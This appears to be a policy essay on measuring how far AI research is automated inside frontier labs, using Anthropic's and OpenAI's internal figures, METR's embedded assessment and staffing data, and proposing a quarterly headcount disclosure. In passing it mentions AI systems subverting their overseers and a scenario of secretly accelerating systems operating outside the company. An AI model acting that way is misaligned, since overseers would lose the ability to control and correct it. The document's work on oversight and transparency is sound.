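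In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of research automation. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the concern is a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that "leads" by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take research.

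An obvious weakness is that Anthropic's own models rate the work. A model might give AI too much credit, or treat a confident plan written by an agent as evidence that the agent was in charge. But a constant error of this kind can't explain much of the rise, because the February result was below 1%. If the rating model had wrongly credited AI with 10% of the work that people led, that result would have been about 10% even if AI had led nothing. To explain more of the rise, the error would have had to grow over the six months, perhaps because agents left more detailed records of their work or because Anthropic changed the rating model.

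Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 workdays don't show which company has automated more. If an agent's hour counted the same as a person's, OpenAI's agents would be doing 3.1 of every 4.1 hours of work, or 76%. But their running time includes a lot of work that people direct, which Anthropic's measure tries to exclude.

### The same months in the hiring record

The table compares these measures with the staffing figures closest in time.

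| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| R&D work led by Claude at Anthropic | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| Employees at Anthropic | about 940 (end of 2024) | about 5,300 (30 September 2026) |
| Open roles at OpenAI | roughly 700 (March 2026) | 749 (21 August 2026) |

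An outsider with only the last two rows would have seen one company growing quickly and another advertising about as many jobs as before. Neither pattern would have suggested a change between February and August. Anthropic's two filed headcounts are also 21 months apart, so they can't show what happened in any particular half-year.

At Anthropic's estimated rate of 25 research hires a month, a 25% drop in hiring would have been distinguishable from chance variation within six months. To detect it, an outsider would have needed a prompt count of people starting research jobs, and that count would not have shown why hiring had fallen.

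The three views make different predictions for a change of this size, but Anthropic's growth makes them hard to test. Suppose that work "led" by Claude is work that people no longer do. In the staffing model used earlier, when AI takes over a quarter of the human work, the number of researchers rises by 10% under the assumptions most favourable to the demand view and falls by 12% under the least favourable. Zeki Data estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by an average of 152% a year, or about 59% in six months. If the company would have grown that fast without further automation, the demand view predicts growth of about 75% and the displacement view about 40%. An observer who saw 55% growth couldn't tell which view was right without knowing how fast the company would have grown without further automation, and nobody outside Anthropic knows that.

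Supporters of the displacement view can cite Anthropic's machine-learning managers, a third of whom said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Only two months earlier, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Either AI reduces hiring while people still lead nearly all the work, or the managers were acting on what they expected Claude to do next. In both cases, the share of work that AI leads is a poor predictor of when hiring changes.

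OpenAI's measurements fit the demand view better. Each experimenter ran more experiments, as the output effect requires, though the extra compute could explain some of the increase. The demand view also predicted that hiring would continue, but anyone who thought nothing had changed would have predicted the same.

The composition view would have done best if outsiders had been able to use it. According to Willison, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents quadrupled in about eight weeks. Pay surely did not quadruple too, so the ratio of agent costs to wages must have risen sharply. Researchers at the 90th percentile also spent almost twelve times as much as the median. But the information needed to calculate either ratio came from OpenAI, so this example supports the use of inside reporting more than the use of staffing data.

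### What an outside team found with inside access

Most of the companies' measures describe activity, such as hours, lines of code and experiments, but METR tried to measure progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, AI use and headcount.

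METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on a capabilities index after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

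A doubling is a large effect, but far smaller than the 45-fold increase in code might suggest. Companies could report very rapid growth in activity for years before progress sped up by a similar factor.

The 80% is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once this is counted. One version of the argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

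labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Doubling both labour (human and AI together) and research compute would double progress, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. Whether the compute should count as a separate cause is debatable, since on this account the company bought it partly because AI had made its researchers more productive.

Estimating AI's contribution to progress requires a count of researchers, because the contribution of extra people has to be subtracted. The labour in the formula includes new employees, so a company that expanded its research staff by 150%, with the same tools and compute, would multiply progress by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66. Anthropic was already hiring quickly before October 2025, so only growth beyond its earlier pace could help explain an acceleration.

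METR could examine explanations that outsiders could only guess at, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But readers can't check most of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

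Companies' public summaries can differ from what they believe in private. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described an overall factor above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Neither statement is false, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a smaller number. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

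A company may understate its automation to reassure regulators or overstate it to attract customers. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in an essay about how its products let businesses take on more work.

Employee surveys can also be unreliable. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff in its February 2026 risk report to judge whether its best model could automate research jobs, because the model had saturated most of the company's tests. Respondents to a wider survey of AI users thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

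### Who should report what

Some people conclude that only reporting from inside the companies can show how far AI research has been automated. The summer of 2026 is good evidence for this view, because automation advanced quickly at two companies while the public staffing record showed almost no sign of it. Job adverts would also give little warning in a more alarming scenario that Toner and colleagues describe, in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret and has few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

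CSET's list of indicators, published in January 2026, has three groups: measures of AI's broad capabilities, benchmarks of skills specific to AI research, and signs of how far automation has progressed inside companies. Outsiders can measure the first two by testing models, but companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so the results can lag behind the models companies are using. The third depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose. Toner and colleagues note that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on automated research.

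Chan and colleagues recommend that companies, governments and third parties share the work of tracking automation. Companies should track how much they have automated, starting with researcher headcount, the division of compute and the capital share. They should also track whether automation speeds up safety research as much as other research, and whether oversight is keeping up, for instance by recording AI systems' permissions and when these systems influence high-stakes decisions. Governments should build systems for confidential reporting on high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert their overseers, compute and capital share. Third parties should estimate headcount and the division of compute from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software that companies could use.

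Chan and colleagues include headcount in their lists for companies and third parties but not in their list for governments, perhaps because they think outsiders can estimate it well enough. The difficulties with job titles and professional profiles suggest that outsiders can't, and a government that already collected figures on compute could add headcount with little extra work.

OpenAI argues that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would go further than confidential reports. It promises to keep publishing even without a requirement. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments and international bodies. A legal requirement to publish would suit a company that already publishes,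 because its rivals would have to reveal as much as it does. It would also make it harder for any company to drop a measure that had become embarrassing.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would deal with selective use of evidence better than a list of required numbers would. However, the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, and METR's experience shows how little of the evidence might reach the public.

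### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies mainly object that disclosing these numbers would help their rivals. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable for details such as how a company divides its compute between research projects, which could reveal what it thinks will work. It is weaker for the number of research engineers, since rivals' recruiters already try to work out who does what.

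Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures only to auditors or key officials, and perhaps publishing totals for the whole industry. With so few frontier companies, totals protect less than they seem to. If three companies report and the total is public, each can subtract its own figure to get the other two's combined figure. Totals can also hide the most important development. If AI did 10% of the research at four of five equally sized companies and 80% at the fifth, the industry average would be 24%, and the public couldn't tell that one company was far ahead. Officials would therefore need confidential reports of each company's figures alongside the totals.

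Privacy is a concern mainly for pay and for records of how individuals spend their time, but headcount can also expose individuals when groups are small. If a company reported that its senior pre-training researchers had gone from three to two, people in the field would probably know who had left. The usual remedy is to merge any group with fewer than, say, ten people into a larger one.

It is harder to stop companies from gaming the measures. If a law applied stricter rules once AI led half of a company's research, the company could have an employee approve each of the agents' plans and classify the work as led by people. Under a headcount rule, the company would have a reason to move researchers into a subsidiary or hire them as contractors. Measures are harder to game when someone can check them against other records, such as payroll or compute. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute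 is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### A minimal staffing disclosure

A short quarterly report would be enough to make headcount much more informative. It would need three things:

- The number of research staff at the end of the quarter, by function and seniority. The functions should at least separate people who choose and interpret experiments, people who implement them and people who check AI's work. Contractors should count, in full-time equivalents.
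- Hires and departures in each group during the quarter, with layoffs, resignations, promotions and transfers shown separately.
- The compute that agents used on behalf of research staff, in physical units such as chip-hours, and as a share of all research compute.

The company should classify people by their duties, not their job titles, and keep the same definitions from one quarter to the next. An auditor could compare the totals with payroll records.

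Two hypothetical companies each start the year with 400 research staff and end it with 480. For simplicity, neither employs people just to check AI's work.

| | Both companies, start of year | Company A, end of year | Company B, end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior research engineers | 120 | 80 | 144 |
| Senior research engineers | 120 | 140 | 144 |
| Research scientists | 160 | 260 | 192 |
| All research staff | 400 | 480 | 480 |
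| Junior engineers hired during the year | – | 10 | 74 |
| Junior engineers who left or were promoted | – | 50 | 50 |
| Agents' share of research compute | 5% | 25% | 6% |

An outsider who saw only total headcount could not tell the two companies apart. The full report shows that company B expanded every group by 20% and barely increased its use of agents. Company A almost stopped hiring junior engineers. As many of them left or were promoted as at B, so the fall in their number came from reduced hiring. Over the same period, agents' share of A's compute rose fivefold, and A recruited many more people to choose experiments. All of this would be explained if agents were displacing junior engineers and increasing the demand for people who choose experiments, and few other explanations would fit.

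Company A might still have changed strategy, and the report wouldn't show whether its agents did good work. But if the company claimed that AI now did most of its engineering, outsiders could compare that claim with the figures. Reporting them would take little extra work, since personnel departments already keep most of the staffing records and OpenAI already tracks how much its researchers' agents use.
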